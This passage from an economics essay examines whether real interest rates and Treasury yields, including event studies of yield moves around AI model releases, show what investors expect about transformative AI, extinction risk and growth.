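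Their better test uses what people expected at the time. It draws on ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, collected by Consensus Economics, a company that surveys professional forecasters. The main version of the test uses the yields on inflation-linked bonds, which only some countries sell. The second version covers more countries and uses the yield on ordinary 10-year bonds minus the inflation that forecasters expected. Chow and colleagues also deducted an estimate of the risk of government default, based on the price of insurance against it. They then measured how far real rates moved when forecasts of growth in GDP or consumption changed.

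| Change measured over | Inflation-linked bonds: coefficient | R² | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation: coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

A coefficient of 0.5 means that when forecasters raised their growth forecast by 1 percentage point, the real rate rose by half a point on average. All twelve coefficients are positive, and most are unlikely to be due to chance. R², the share of the movement in real rates that the growth forecasts account for, never exceeds a tenth.

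These results are much stronger evidence that growth affects interest rates than that people can infer growth from interest rates. For five-year changes in expected consumption growth, the coefficient is 0.63 and R² is 0.10. In a regression with one explanatory variable, R² equals the slope in one direction multiplied by the slope in the other, so the slope from interest rates back to growth is 0.10/0.63, or 0.16. Most increases in interest rates had some other cause, so when real rates rose by 1 point in these data, expected growth typically rose by only about 0.16 points. Dividing the 1-point rise by 0.63 would give 1.6 points, about ten times too much.

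A forecast of 30% growth should still show up in interest rates, because the average coefficient of 0.53 is close to the γ of 0.5 that put *r* at 16% in the Ramsey rule. But applying the coefficient to such fast growth means extrapolating far beyond the data. To keep out unreliable data, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which forecasters changed their expected growth rate by more than half a point between surveys, whereas transformative AI would raise expected growth by about 28 points.

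The evidence that growth *causes* rates to rise is also incomplete. Chow and colleagues planned to test this with announcements of valuable new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The 2023 draft contains only a one-sentence plan for this test, marked "In progress".

Other economists have studied much longer periods and doubt that the relationship is dependable. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, using US data back to 1890, didn't find the positive link between productivity growth and real rates that standard theory predicts. Claudio Borio and colleagues also found no stable link in data from many countries since the nineteenth century. Paul Schmelzing's archival work is even harder to reconcile with the Ramsey rule, because he estimates that real rates have fallen steadily for centuries, including during the industrial revolution. If interest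 rates fell during the last great acceleration in growth, they might not rise before the next one.

Chow and colleagues reply that these studies mismeasure the real rate. For older bonds, researchers have to guess what inflation lenders expected, usually by extrapolating from past inflation, which can be badly wrong when inflation is changing. In September 2023, this method would have predicted US inflation of 3.7% for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the two estimates of the real rate would have differed by one percentage point. Lenders in earlier centuries also faced a serious risk that kings and governments wouldn't repay them. That risk probably explains why Schmelzing's estimates jump during the Napoleonic wars, and some of the long decline may reflect governments becoming more reliable borrowers.

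They also think some researchers confuse short-run effects with long-run ones. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a year or two, so high rates coincide with low growth even if higher expected growth raises rates over decades.

The criticism of the older data is fair, but it doesn't make the newer data more informative. Inflation-linked bonds measure the real rate well, but they cover only a few decades, in which nothing like transformative AI happened. The older records include an industrial revolution but measure the real rate poorly. The claim that a very large acceleration would raise interest rates therefore depends more on the theory than on either set of data.

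### Do people save less when they expect to die?

The evidence on extinction is even weaker. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of how existential risk affects real interest rates and found essentially none, so they turned to research on people who learn that they may live longer or die sooner.

When a new AIDS treatment reached some areas of Malawi before others, people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, researchers gave accurate information to people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946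 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy went with 3% more years of schooling.

These studies make it credible that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but we can't infer from them how much extinction risk would raise interest rates. Going to college isn't the same as buying a bond, and a person who expects to die young may still save for her children. Her decision also has no noticeable effect on the market, because everyone else goes on lending. Extinction would kill the children and the other lenders too, so the risk of it should reduce saving by more than an individual's illness does, but nobody has measured by how much.

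Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, since it affected whole countries at once, but Chow and colleagues have given conflicting accounts of the research on it. In their original post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less. In their paper, published ten months later, they wrote that greater fear went with *more* saving in several studies by the economist Joel Slemrod and his co-authors.

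The original papers support the post. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found that Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for their economic circumstances and other characteristics. It adds that this broadly agrees with evidence on national saving over time and across countries. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) had started from the same idea, that a greater threat shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared countries, and even Chow and colleagues' paper reports that greater fear went with less saving across 19 rich countries in the 1980s.

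This evidence is all correlational and concerns saving rather than interest rates. The cited market evidence concerns share prices. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, shares fell further in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles. Another study of the crisis concluded that investors had thought the use of nuclear weapons very unlikely.

However, many people might survive a nuclear war, and the prospect of a disaster with survivors tends to *lower* interest rates. The size of the effect depends on γ. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, and that bonds still pay afterwards. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to people after the disaster. A dollar next year is therefore worth 1% more on average, and *r* falls by about 1 percentage point. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much after the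 disaster, and *r* falls by about 3 percentage points.

A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise *r* by about 1 point. If γ is 1 and investors see a half-percent yearly chance each of extinction and of a disaster people would survive, the two effects cancel and the interest rate doesn't change, even though investors expect a catastrophe about once a century. Lenders would also demand a higher yield if governments might default after a disaster. The lower saving that Russett and Slemrod found may mean that people who feared nuclear war mostly didn't expect to live through it. Interest rates would be a poor guide to fears of an AI disaster that people expected to survive.

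### What AI companies' spending implies

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works for the investment firm Point72, infer from AI companies' investment that expected growth is high. They reason that companies wouldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres unless they expected the computers to become productive enough to recover the cost.

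They begin with the $155 billion that the five big technology companies invested in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and the companies were only replacing it, they must have owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to how productive the equipment is. The companies' spending from 2024 to 2027, which Wachter and Wachter put at $2,452 billion, must therefore expand the stock to its new size and replace whatever wears out along the way. This gives:

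**rise in productivity = (I/K + 1 − d)/(1 + 3d)**

*I* is the total investment over the four years, *K* is the original stock and *d* is the share that wears out each year. With these numbers, productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of 2.7 for the companies to break even.

They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If neither comes, AI adds about 5% to US GDP by 2030. One jump raises that to 20%, and two raise it to 58%. For later years they use share prices, which they think imply a 4% yearly chance of another jump and average long-run growth of roughly 7% a year.

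The estimate depends on the executives' judgement, which could be wrong. Companies also spent heavily on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and demand never justified it. Each company may be building as if it will win most of the market, in which case their combined investment overstates what any of them could reasonably expect from the technology as a whole. $1,090 billion of the total is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the companies has given formal guidance. Wachter and Wachter also assumed the 50% chances, to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

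The most important result for the interest-rate check is that *r* rises little in Wachter and Wachter's model. In the version where AI has become almost the whole economy, each jump nearly doubles consumption, which adds about 3.7 points to average yearly growth. If that growth were certain, the Ramsey rule with γ at 1 would add the same 3.7 points to *r*. In their model, *r* rises by about half a point. The model separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption, which the Ramsey rule combines in γ. Wachter and Wachter set dislike of risk at 3 and keep dislike of uneven consumption at 1, so the people in the model are fairly cautious. In any given year there's a 96% chance that no jump comes, and cautious people keep saving for that case. The uncertainty instead raises the extra expected return that shares must offer over safe bonds by about 3 points.

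The yield on government bonds might rise by even less. If AI raised growth by 2 points a year for thirty years, US government debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to about 65%, and lenders would worry less about default. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase, leaving the yield only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher. Their model doesn't include extinction, but by the earlier formula, a 10% chance of it over thirty years would add 0.35 points to the yield, which the lower risk of default could cancel.

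## Did bond yields move when new AI models were released?

Long-term interest rates tended to fall around the dates when the leading companies released new AI models, even though rates have risen since 2022. Andrews and Farboodi found this using an *event study*, which compares a price shortly before some news with the price shortly after it. They published their first version in July 2025 and a much expanded one in July 2026.

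The main problem with using the level of interest rates as evidence is that nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. An event study avoids this by comparing prices before and after AI news. Ageing, government debt and people's impatience hardly change in six weeks, so they affect both prices about equally. The difference between the prices therefore reflects the AI news and any other news from the same weeks.

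Other news should raise yields about as often as it lowers them, so its effects partly cancel when averaged over many releases. Suppose a yield typically drifts by 30 basis points, up or down, over six weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. If one new model lowered the yield by 10 basis points, nobody could tell. But averaged over 30 separate six-week periods, the typical drift shrinks to about 5.5 basis points (30/√30), and an average fall of 10 starts to become noticeable.

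An event study measures only changes in investors' beliefs. If investors expected GPT-5 to be exactly as good as it was, its release should not have moved yields, however likely they thought transformative AI was. The method can therefore show whether news about AI makes investors revise the probability they assign to transformative AI, but it can't produce a probability to compare with a researcher's 10% estimate.

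### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi used releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by having users choose between pairs of answers. Their list has 30 dates, with one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. The first is 30 November 2022, for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the last is 11 December 2025, for GPT-5.2.

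The study used government bonds rather than shares because a bond's payments are fixed. If investors trust the government to pay, a change in the bond's price means they value future money differently.

For each release, they looked at two windows, 15 trading days (about three weeks) and 30 trading days on either side. The days before a release matter because news leaks. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

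With so many releases, the windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on Tuesday 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that Thursday. The Wednesday was both the day after one release and the day before another. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression, which in the shorter window treats that Wednesday as follows:

**change in yield on 6 August = α₊₁ + α₋₁ + other news**

Here α₊₁ is the typical change on the day after a release, and α₋₁ is the typical change on the day before. The regression has an equation like this for every trading day, with one α for each release whose window includes that day. It estimates the values of α that fit best. The sum of the αs across the window is the total change around a typical release.

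This correction for overlap works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 probably didn't surprise investors equally. Andrews and Farboodi concede this, but think an imperfect correction is better than ignoring the overlap.

### Could the falls be chance?

Treasury yields fell around new AI model releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities. They generally began falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release and were still lower six weeks after it. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

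Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to judge whether this was chance. In the *permutation test*, a computer picks 5,000 sets of false release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and repeats the regression for each set. If few of the false sets produce a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

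The permutation test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year, but they may not be, because a company might rush out a model when a rival releases one. The *time-shift test* allows for this by keeping the real dates, including any clusters, and shifting the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If the releases caused the falls in yields, the falls should mostly disappear when the record is shifted. This test assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it drops the eight latest dates and uses only 22.

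They examined twelve series of Treasury and TIPS yields. One of the twelve might fall a long way by chance, so they compared the most extreme change among them with the most extreme change in each false version. The table gives the corrected p-values for all the releases and for two groups of releases, which they separated using Metaculus forecasts.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
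|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 dates | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four p-values for the average over all 30 release dates is below 0.05. Trying two windows also makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. Andrews and Farboodi explain how to correct for this by doubling the smaller p-value for each test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. On its own, the average is only suggestive evidence.

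### Releases that brought general AI closer

A new model can disappoint, so averaging across all releases could hide how investors react to good and bad news. Andrews and Farboodi separated the two using a Metaculus question about when someone will announce the first general AI system, defined as a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved closer to the present around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13.

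Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved the forecast date forward, and changed little around the 13 disappointing ones. The falls were significant in both windows under the permutation test, and doubling the smaller p-value, as before, gives 0.014. In the shorter window, yields also fell more when the forecast date moved forward more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year TIPS (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly). In the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22 and no longer significant.

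This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule leads us to expect, since *r* should rise when transformative AI looks closer.

It's also odd that yields didn't rise when releases disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these 13 releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 dates and 1.3 points around the other 17. But by the autumn of 2023 that forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise. The averages come almost entirely from the first few releases, so they hardly explain what happened in 2024 and 2025.

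The correlation is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.003 implies. To calculate the p-value, Andrews and Farboodi shuffled the 30 forecast changes at random, as if each were a separate observation. But some releases were very close together. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. The windows around these two releases share all but one day at each end, so they record almost the same changes in yields and forecasts. Several other groups of releases are also only days apart. Counting such similar observations as separate evidence makes a chance correlation look more significant than it is.

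### Did investors change their minds about doom or bliss?

If investors came to think that extinction and unlimited wealth were both less likely, they would value future money more, and yields would fall. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this change in beliefs could be the only cause of the fall in yields by comparing the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS that pay out on the same date.

Suppose investors see an 80% chance that money will still matter in twenty years. An ordinary Treasury that pays a dollar at that date costs 40 cents today, and a TIPS that pays an inflation-adjusted dollar costs 60 cents. If the 80% rises to 84%, both prices rise by 5%, to 42 and 63 cents, and their ratio stays at two thirds. Both bonds are worthless in the futures where money doesn't matter, so the probability of those futures doesn't affect the ratio.

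In the data, Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS. The change is marginally significant at nine years and clearer at longer maturities. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something else too, and Andrews and Farboodi think investors may have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

Lower expected inflation would move the ratio, but it wouldn't by itself explain why TIPS yields fell. Changed odds of doom or bliss could still account for that whole fall, with inflation explaining only why ordinary Treasuries did better.

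To estimate how far beliefs moved, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model based on what TIPS prices imply about loans that start ten years from now. In the notation used earlier, the model gives:

**change in rate = change in δ + γ × change in g − ½γ² × n × change in V**

δ covers bliss as well as extinction, since the two have the same effect on bonds, and *n* is the length of the loan in years. A change in δ or *g* moves the rates on all loans equally, while a change in uncertainty, *V*, affects longer loans more. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, whatever the length of the loan, which suggests that uncertainty wasn't the cause. If so, and if γ is 2, investors must have cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points per release, or their yearly probability of extinction or bliss by 0.098 points, or some of both.

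If we add up these small numbers over 30 releases, the yearly probability of doom or bliss would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Since a probability can't go below zero, it would have had to start at 2.9% or more. In the model, this yearly chance starts ten years from now, which implies at least a 45% chance of doom or bliss during the second and third decades. At the end of 2022, lenders wanted only about 1.6% a year for those decades. Subtracting 2.9 points for AI leaves −1.3%, whereas Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8% for a world without transformative AI.

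The growth explanation isn't much easier to believe. It implies that expected yearly growth fell by 1.47 percentage points in total. If investors started at 1.8%, the figure Chow and colleagues use for a future without transformative AI, they would now expect growth of about 0.3% a year, during the largest investment boom in the industry's history.

The totals could mislead, however, because the model compares release dates with other dates. If investors' fears or hopes grew between releases and shrank around them, the falls wouldn't accumulate, and the starting probability could be lower. But it's strange for surprises to go the same way so often. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a 20-year single-payment bond by about 2%, so anyone who had spotted the pattern could have bought bonds before each expected release and sold them a few weeks later. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied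 changes surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible. They also list other explanations, in some of which yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth.

We can't even tell from the model whether investors' fear of extinction rose or fell, which is the more serious problem for anyone checking an extinction estimate. Suppose a release raised investors' yearly probability of extinction by 0.1 points and lowered their growth forecast by 0.1 points. With γ at 2, yields would change by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points, almost exactly the fall that Andrews and Farboodi found, even though investors had become more afraid.

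### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), was more confident about what the falls meant. It covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. It estimated that the yearly probability of doom or bliss fell by 0.132 points per release. Andrews and Farboodi raised the estimate to 0.208 points two months later, in a version that mostly replaced averages with medians. The new version was titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" when it introduced the paper that month.

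Every version of the paper argues that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI seems to move the price of bonds that have no direct connection with it. The explanation for the direction of the move changed. The 2025 version said investors were probably expecting slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. By July 2026, the paper reported that yields fell most when AI progress looked faster, and said the data couldn't distinguish between that reading and several more optimistic ones.

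The list of release dates also changed. For OpenAI's o1, the 2025 versions used the full release in December 2024, while the 2026 version uses the preview in September 2024. Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to January 2025, and Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024. The 2026 version also drops DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Each choice is defensible, but such choices can decide whether a borderline result is statistically significant. Andrews and Farboodi still find that yields fall after the encouraging releases when they add DeepSeek and Meta, for a total of 44 dates, though with less statistical significance.

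### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original list were *closed*, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers and sells access. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, modify it and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases, including releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

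Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University and an advising fellow of a Microsoft institute, found that in the three weeks after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower than at the start of the window. After an open-weight release, it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, although the rise after open-weight releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones. TIPS yields moved less, falling 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising 7 to 9 after open-weight ones.

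The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero. If AI progress itself made investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes, open-weight models should have lowered yields too, since the technology is much the same. Counting the open-weight releases would also remove most of the very large totals from the simple model, because they would have reversed the effect of the closed ones.

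Björkegren offers several possible reasons for the difference. Open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow. With closed models, more of the gains may stay with a few large firms. Or investors may think open-weight models are more likely to bring rapid growth or disaster. He also warns that the two kinds of release may have coincided with different news.

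His results conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's on one important point. He found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer and those that pushed it back. This may be because he mixed open and closed models, whose opposite effects could cancel. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when the forecast moved closer, but he describes that estimate as extremely imprecise. The yield response also didn't depend on how well a model scored, how far it was behind the best one, or whether an open-weight model came from China.

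The comparison between open and closed models also has overlapping windows. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5. Their shorter windows share 29 of 31 trading days, so those days can't show yields rising after one release and falling after the other. The regression has to estimate the difference from releases that are further apart, and there are few of them.

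### Too few releases and too much other news

The windows around the 30 releases overlap, so they contain much less information than 30 separate windows would. The 38 months in the study have about 800 trading days, enough for at most 26 of the shorter windows or 13 of the longer ones without overlap. In the earlier example, a yield drifted by 30 basis points over six weeks, which would be about 42 over twelve. Averaged over 13 separate windows, that drift is still almost 12 basis points. This is larger than the effect Andrews and Farboodi are trying to measure, so the weaker results from the longer window are unsurprising.

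In 2025, the average trading day fell inside nearly four of the longer windows, so almost no days outside the windows were left for comparison. That year also had unusual economic news. Andrews and Farboodi had ended their first study at the close of 2024 partly to avoid the tariff announcements that followed, but more than half the dates in the new version come from 2025. NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty* describes how, during the tariff conflict, the 30-year Treasury yield climbed in late May to 5.2%, its highest level since before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May. Earlier releases have a similar problem, because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude came out.

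To check for such coincidences, Andrews and Farboodi removed every possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell after the encouraging releases every time, although removing some sets made the result statistically insignificant. They also controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. When they compared the releases with dates drawn only from days with central bank meetings, inflation figures, jobs reports or bond auctions, the falls at long maturities were still unusual. The encouraging releases lowered yields in each of the three periods they examined separately. Together, these checks make it unlikely that one crisis or one kind of announcement produced the whole pattern.

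A shorter window picks up less unrelated news. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, report that the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 releases, and by 9.0 in a fifteen-day window. If most of the fall happens within those three days, unrelated news is a less likely cause. But the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study found no significant change in a window of five days on each side of a release, and Björkegren's contrast between open and closed models also shrinks at that length.

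It is unclear how much news releases carry. If investors learned a lot from them, yields should have moved more than usual in either direction. In both 2025 versions, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields moved no more than at other times but fell more often than they rose, which they said they hadn't expected. Share prices suggest that investors do learn something. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive ones in the three days around 29 major releases, by almost four times as much as around 36 releases from lesser providers. As with Nvidia's rise, though, this may reflect news about profits rather than about growth or extinction.

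Studying more releases won't necessarily settle whether bond yields respond to them. Companies now release models so often that the periods over which yield changes are measured overlap. Shorter periods would avoid the overlap but miss any reaction to information that leaked before the release.

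## Could rates stay low even if investors expected transformative AI?

A low interest rate is evidence against transformative AI only if investors who expected such AI would push rates up. Several economists have described economies in which investors wouldn't do this, in some cases to explain why bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. In most of these economies, AI speeds up growth, but a future dollar stays valuable to the people who set the price of safe bonds. In the notation used earlier, *m* is near or above 1 instead of near 0.

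If *m* is above 1, the prospect of AI lowers *r*. Suppose bondholders see a 10% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, and a bond payment would be worth three times as much to them in that case (*m* = 3). The bond's price rises by 20% (1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2), and the 30-year rate falls by about 0.6 percentage points. With γ at 1, *m* reaches 3 only if the bondholder's consumption falls by two thirds, but with γ at 4 a fall of 24% is enough.

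### Bondholders who live on wages

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled an AI that can do most human work. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to the summary on Marginal Revolution. Rates fall slightly for loans of every length, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few of those assets and depend on wages, which AI threatens. They expect to become poorer while the economy booms, so they value future dollars more and accept a lower return on bonds. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, similarly suggests that households afraid of losing their jobs may save more and buy safe assets.

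The Ramsey rule can still describe these people if *g* is the growth of their own consumption. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, *r* is zero when bondholders expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, however fast everyone else's grows. But in Maresca's model, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe loans rises from 6% to over 20%.

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) started from a similar worry in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* but reached the opposite result. In that model too, AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. But a household's share of the AI workforce depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer gets a 10% larger share. Households therefore try to build up more capital before then, but because they can't all get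 ahead of one another, they give up consumption without gaining a larger share.

More saving would normally lower interest rates, but here savers can buy capital instead of bonds. If there's a 3% chance that AI arrives next year, and each $100 of capital would then bring its owner AI workers worth $300, that chance is worth about $9. Nobody would lend unless the loan paid roughly 9 percentage points more than capital earns from production. Maresca used timelines based on Cotra's and Metaculus' forecasts, assumed growth of 30% after AI arrives, and found that one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

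Real rates of 2% or 3% would therefore be strong evidence against transformative AI under the 2025 model but almost no evidence under the later one. The difference depends largely on whether worried workers would buy safe bonds or a stake in AI, which we can't infer from bond yields alone.

### Owners who save their gains

In the model in Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI also replaces workers, but the people who price bonds gain from it. These are capitalists, who own all the assets and save a larger share of their income as they get richer, while workers spend all their wages. When AI moves income from wages to profits, total saving rises, and the return that savers demand eventually falls.

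In the long run, this gives a simple formula:

**r = ρ/(1 + θW)**

*W* is the capitalists' wealth, and θ (theta) measures how much they enjoy being wealthy, apart from anything they buy, which gives them a reason to keep saving even at a return below ρ. When their consumption *C* is steady, the return they need is only *r* = ρ − θ*C*. Steady consumption also equals the return on their wealth, so *C* = *rW*. Combining these equations gives *r* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*). If ρ is 4% and θ*W* is 1, *r* is 2%. If AI then doubles the capitalists' wealth, *r* falls to about 1.3%.

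At first, however, the investment boom uses up resources, and the prospect of fast-growing consumption keeps *r* high. It falls sharply only once the capitalists have become much richer. In a version for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Caballero adds that optimism pushes the real rate *up* during the boom, because capitalists have to postpone consumption to pay for the new equipment. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) describes something like this early stage. In June 2026, Treasury yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because companies were selling so many bonds to pay for AI.

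A long-term rate could still fall, because it roughly averages the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the loan. If they expect 4% for ten years and 1.5% for the next twenty, the 30-year rate is about 2.3%. But TIPS yields in August 2026 implied higher rates after the first decade than during it. The boom might last longer than a decade, but the yields give no sign that investors expect Caballero's low-rate future to arrive within thirty years.

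His model also weakens the link between interest rates and beliefs about technology. In it, the same AI can lead to an economy with little capital and a high interest rate, or to one with a lot of capital and a low rate. The outcome depends on whether investors stay confident, and a loss of confidence partway through can cause a crash that leads to the low-capital outcome. A low rate could therefore reflect what investors expect of one another as well as what they expect of AI.

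Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and doesn't claim that it explains current prices. But he notes that the effect of AI news on long-term rates can depend on who collects the profits. That fits one of Björkegren's explanations for the contrast between closed and open-weight releases.

### Safer government debt

Chow and colleagues treat Treasury yields as compensation for waiting, but yields also compensate investors for the risk that the government's finances deteriorate. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that good news about AI reduces the compensation for this risk. When the economy grows faster, US tax revenue rises at least as fast, while much of the government's spending hardly changes. According to Congressional Budget Office figures they cite, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and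 save only $43 billion on benefits and other automatic spending. Faster growth should have the opposite effect.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. If bond prices fully reflected this, Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. An extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year would hold the debt to 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%.

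These calculations are consistent with the Ramsey rule. Kung, Lustig and Paron assume that in the long run the underlying real rate rises about one-for-one with growth. Without that assumption, the $1.3 trillion would be $2.5 trillion. In their account, Treasury yields fall because the rest of the yield shrinks by more than the real rate rises. Less than 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year would be enough to produce the fall of 6.6 basis points they report around AI releases.

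The size of the effect is very uncertain. Elsewhere, the same post puts the fall in yields at 101 basis points instead of 70, and it gives two different figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth. Wachter and Wachter estimated a far smaller benefit from lower default risk, of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for 2 points of extra growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron's effect is 35 to 70 times as large per 0.1 points of growth, although it also includes lower expected inflation.

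Andrews and Farboodi tested whether Treasury yields fell around AI releases because lenders had come to see US government debt as safer. If so, insurance that pays out when the government defaults should have become cheaper. Apart from some early movement, the price of five-year insurance moved about as usual around the releases, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. If only the government had become safer, we might also expect corporate bond yields to have risen relative to Treasury yields after encouraging releases, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi warn that this comparison is hard to interpret, because AI news may also change the risk of lending to companies.

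The insurance prices are a weaker objection than they look, because a government that controls its own currency can let inflation erode its debt without missing a payment, and the insurance wouldn't pay out. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute 39 of their 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, and the rest to lower compensation for the risks of long loans and a higher value placed on holding Treasuries. None of these changes has to affect the price of default insurance. In their account, the fall in TIPS yields would have to come from the changes in risk compensation and the value of holding Treasuries.

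AI may also help the government's finances less than assumed. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) reports an estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could erase more than half of the saving. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists several reasons, including support for displaced workers, higher interest rates and a shift of income from labour to capital that lowers the average tax rate. The same shift lowers interest rates in Maresca's later model and in Caballero's, so we can't simply add the three effects.

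Government debt can also become only so much safer, because once lenders see almost no risk, there is no more compensation for risk to remove. This effect could easily offset the rise in *r* from an extra point of growth, but not the rise from growth of 30%, which would be about 28 percentage points with γ at 1.

### Insurance against being left behind

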